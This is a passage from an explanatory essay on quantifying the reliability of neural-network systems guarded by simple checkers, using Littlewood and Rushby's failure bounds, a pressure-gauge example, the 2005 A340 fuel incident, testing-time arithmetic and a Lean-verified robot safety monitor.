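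The bound is also an average, whereas each plant has a single checker that is either perfect or not. If pB is one in 1,000 and 1,000 plants each develop their own checker, about 999 of them will never accept a wrong reading in this way, and the remaining one may accept every mistake the network makes. If all the plants install the same checker, either all of them are safe or all are exposed.

Testing can't easily show that a checker is perfect. Zhao and colleagues point out that in the worst case, even an endless run of successful tests adds no confidence in perfection, because a program with a tiny failure rate would also have passed them. They therefore also consider "quasi-perfect" systems, whose chance of failure is below some small number ε. For a reactor that needs its protection system about twice a year for 50 years, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance that the system never fails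 when needed. If pB now means the probability that the checker is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

With pA at 10⁻³, pB at 10⁻² and ε at 10⁻⁴, the first term is about ten times the second. Engineers need a much smaller ε to get the full benefit of multiplying pA by pB.

### Shared causes

The result assumes that pA and pB are known. In practice, assessors estimate both, and evidence about one can change their estimate of the other. If the network's mistakes in testing show that the team misunderstood how the tank works, assessors should also have less confidence in the checker. Littlewood and Rushby handle this for two-channel systems such as Sizewell's by adding a probability C that a shared cause defeats both channels. Their example sets C at 10⁻⁵, the lowest value that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for shared causes. With pA at 10⁻³ and pB at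 10⁻², the total failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and half of it comes from C.

For a system that runs continuously under a monitor, they use failures per hour:

undetected failure rate ≤ M1 + FA × PB1.

FA is the failure rate of the monitored component, here the network. PB1 is the probability that the checker is imperfect at catching failures. M1 is the rate of failures from mechanisms that the network and the checker share. For example, if the tank's camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture, the network reads that picture correctly and the checker receives a steady, plausible pressure.

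Suppose FA is 10⁻² per hour, PB1 is 10⁻³, and M1 is 10⁻⁴ per hour, or about one shared failure every 14 months. The product of FA and PB1 is 10⁻⁵ per hour, but adding M1 raises the bound to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, eleven times as high. Making the checker a thousand times less likely to be imperfect would only lower the bound to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. A separate pressure switch would help much more, because it doesn't use the camera.

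Littlewood and Rushby think that suitable design can make M1 small. This is harder for a car, where the checker often needs the same kind of perception as the system it checks.

### Errors that break no rule

The formula also assumes that a perfect checker would catch every failure. Littlewood and Rushby discuss the choice of rules separately and warn that "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". A perfect checker for the gauge still accepts 6.9 bar when the pressure is 6.0, because the reading breaks no rule. One way to include such errors, which goes beyond the published formula, is to add a term that uses the coverage c, the share of wrong outputs that violate at least one check:

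undetected failure rate ≤ M1 + FA × PB1 + FA × (1 − c).

At 90% coverage, the new term is 10⁻² × 0.1, or 10⁻³ per hour. The total becomes 1.11 × 10⁻³ per hour, or about one undetected dangerous misreading every 900 hours. Errors that break no rule account for 90% of this total. The table shows the effect of improving one quantity tenfold while keeping the others fixed.

| Improvement | New bound per hour |
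|---|---|
| None | 1.11 × 10⁻³ |
| Checker ten times less likely to be imperfect | 1.10 × 10⁻³ |
| Shared failures ten times rarer | 1.02 × 10⁻³ |
| Coverage raised from 90% to 99% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Network failures ten times rarer | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Formally verifying the checker would be the least useful of these four options. Improving the network looks like the best one, but retraining can also lower the coverage, in which case the bound improves by much less than in the table.

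The new term disappears when the rules test directly for the harm, as with an aircraft that must stay inside a block of airspace, or when the system matches a complete table of answers. Proving the checker correct is much more worthwhile in those cases.

The formula counts only undetected failures. Littlewood and Rushby leave recovery after an alarm to later work, but a fallback that fails once in 1,000 alarms would add roughly another 10⁻⁵ failures per hour to the tank's total.

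### False alarms as a separate risk

Adding a monitor creates a new risk, that it will reject a good output. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of these false alarms separately, as M2 plus PB2 times the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise them. M2 covers shared causes of false alarms, and PB2 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect. The total risk per hour is the loss from an undetected failure times its rate, plus the loss from a false alarm times its rate.

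For the gauge, suppose again that a wrong reading does 50 units of damage and an unnecessary call to the operator does 1. Without a checker, the network's mistakes do 50 × 10⁻², or 0.5 units of damage an hour. With the checker, undetected mistakes do about 0.06 units, and calls about real mistakes add another 0.01. The checker therefore reduces the damage by about 0.43 units an hour. False alarms outweigh this reduction if they come more often than about once every 2.3 hours, which is one in about 8,000 readings at one picture a second. A checker that wrongly rejected one reading in 1,000 would be worse than no checker.

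If a wrong reading could burst the tank and cause 50,000 units of damage, the same calculation would justify more than 400 false alarms an hour. No operator would keep answering that many, so the calculation stops being useful at a much lower rate.

Littlewood and Rushby say that where a false alarm has serious consequences, the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect (PB2) must be very low, for example one in a million. A PB2 of about one in 1,000 may be enough if tests without a false alarm show that even an imperfect monitor would raise one at a rate of only about 10⁻³.

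But a perfect monitor is, again, only one that always follows its rule. The monitor that blanked the pilots' displays on Flight 903 followed its rule exactly. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design there. They suggest alternatives such as adding checksums to the data. Checksums would have shown whether the data bus was corrupting the roll rate, and nobody would have had to decide how fast an airliner can roll.

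### The warning that the A340 suppressed

An attempt to avoid false alarms can create a shared cause of failure. For example, in February 2005 an Airbus A340 ran short of fuel in two of its tanks (UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch, 2005). It had two fuel computers, and the healthier one was supposed to control the pumping between tanks.

Both computers had given trouble before the aircraft left Hong Kong, and the crew had reset them. Shortly after take-off one reported a fault again, and this time the reset failed. The AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) records no further fuel warnings during the flight.

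About 11 hours after take-off, at 38,000 feet, the first engine lost power. The pilots suspected a leak. A few minutes later the fourth engine began to lose power, and they opened valves that let every engine draw on the other tanks. The fourth engine recovered, and the aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

According to the AAIB, the main fuel computer could no longer send commands or warnings, but it may have kept control because the other computer was in even worse condition. Since one fuel computer still counted as working, the warning computer ignored the separate device that had detected the low fuel.

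The separate device therefore worked and had its own measurements, but one condition made it depend on the system it was checking. If a condition like this suppresses the alarm in half of the cases where the fuel system fails, the rate of undetected failures is half the fuel system's failure rate, even with perfect measurements. The condition was also a poor trade-off because, as Littlewood and Rushby note, a false fuel warning would probably have done little harm, since the pilots would have worked through their standard checks.

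In one recommendation, the investigators asked the US regulator to review all large airliners to ensure that any low-fuel warning was independent of the systems that control and measure the fuel. The recommendation is reproduced in the *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority.

### How much testing a claim needs

Testing can supply some of the numbers in the formula. If a system fails with probability p in each hour, its chance of running for n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want n to be large enough that such a system would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

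| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with one system |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 13 days |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The last row covers the rate that regulators require for catastrophic failures in airliners. Bloomfield and Rushby put the testing time at 115,000 years because they use a weaker standard. By that standard, without any other information, n hours without a failure give only about even odds of getting through the next n hours without one. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

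A strong argument that the checker is probably perfect can replace years of testing. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁵ by testing the whole system takes 34 years. The product FA × PB1 gives the same rate after 300 hours of testing the network, if engineers can also justify a one-in-1,000 probability that the checker is imperfect. They would base that probability on the checker's simplicity, formal proof and careful review. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for well-verified software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

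The other terms still need their own evidence. To show at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence, the engineers need to collect about 300 dangerous misreadings and find that the checks catch them all. If the network makes one every 100 hours, this takes 30,000 hours, or more than three years. They can collect misreadings faster by deliberately photographing dials in steam and bad light, but the mix of errors then differs from that in normal operation, so the coverage may differ too.

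Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. If every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, the chance of surviving t more hours after n failure-free ones is n / (n + t). This is 50% for another n hours and only 9% for another 10n. Suppose instead that careful design and verification have already made the assessors 95% confident that a system has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby say that n failure-free hours then make another 10n likely, and a worst-case calculation puts the chance at 96% or more. Most of that chance comes from the prior confidence, because a system that is 95% likely to have no faults is at least 95% likely never to fail.

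A system can enter service in stages. If the first year involves 100,000 hours of use across all copies, 10,000 hours of testing beforehand are enough. A failure-free first year then supports a larger fleet in the second, and so on. The first users face more risk than later ones, although the estimated risk has to be acceptable from the start. The argument also assumes that future operation will resemble past operation, so a software update can undermine it.

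This kind of prior confidence doesn't extend to the neural network. A gauge reader that is right 97.3% of the time is imperfect, and nobody can inspect its weights for faults as they can inspect a short program. Its failure rate has to be measured by testing, and measured again whenever it is retrained. If the network is replaced and a simple checker stays the same, the existing evidence for the checker still holds, but the share of mistakes it catches has to be measured again on the new network.

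The tests also have to be a fair sample of real use, and someone has to know the right answer to each one. Successive pictures don't count as separate tests. The camera takes 3,600 an hour, but if steam covers the dial for that hour, they are closer to one test. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about reactors, counting a demand as the whole episode from the moment the reactor leaves safe operation until it shuts down, rather than each cycle of the control program.

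### Four different guarantees

When someone calls a system like this "guaranteed", the word can stand for any of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it means for the tank | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output obeys the rules | A check on every output | Every accepted reading lies between 0 and 10 bar | The reading is 6.9 and the pressure is 6.0 |
| The checker matches its policy | A proof about the code | The code rejects exactly the readings that the written rules forbid | The limit of 1 bar per second is too loose |
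| The failure rate is below a bound | Tests, plus arguments about coverage, shared causes and the checker | At most 1.11 × 10⁻³ undetected dangerous misreadings an hour | Any particular reading, or all of them after conditions change |
| The answer is true | A complete specification or an independent measurement | The pressure is what the reading says | The independent measurement |

A recent proof shows how far the first two claims are from the last. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a safety monitor for a robot that works next to people, written in Lean 4, a language for both programs and computer-checked proofs. The monitor receives the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed, the force between robot and person, and an emergency signal. It compares the measurements with fixed limits, assigns one of four risk levels, and chooses an action: continue, slow down, stop, or make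 an emergency stop. For example, too much force raises the risk to "danger" and stops the robot, even if the measured distance is safe.

The proofs establish that the monitor always chooses an action that the policy permits for the risk level, that it lets the robot continue at full speed only when it has rated the situation safe, and that it never intervenes more than the policy requires. They apply to the code that runs, which avoids the errors that translating a verified design into a separate program could introduce.

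All three theorems hold for any limits the user enters. If a robot arm needs 0.35 metres to stop and someone mistakenly sets the stopping limit at 0.035 metres, every theorem remains true, but the arm can hit a person. Rashid leaves each application to choose its own limits, does not cover sensor readings in the proof, and has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot.

A proof like this is good evidence that PB1 is small, but PB1 is only one factor in one term of the formula. The proof doesn't make PB1 zero, because the written policy may misstate what the engineers meant, and it doesn't address coverage or shared causes of failure. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that proofs about neural networks are useful in practice only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole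 system.

The third claim is the one insurers and regulators can use, because it lets them compare risks. It applies to a long run of readings, so the operator can't use it to judge whether the reading on the screen is correct. To check that reading, the plant needs a second way to measure the pressure, such as an electronic sensor on the tank. If the sensor is reliable enough to settle every doubtful reading, the plant may not need the camera.
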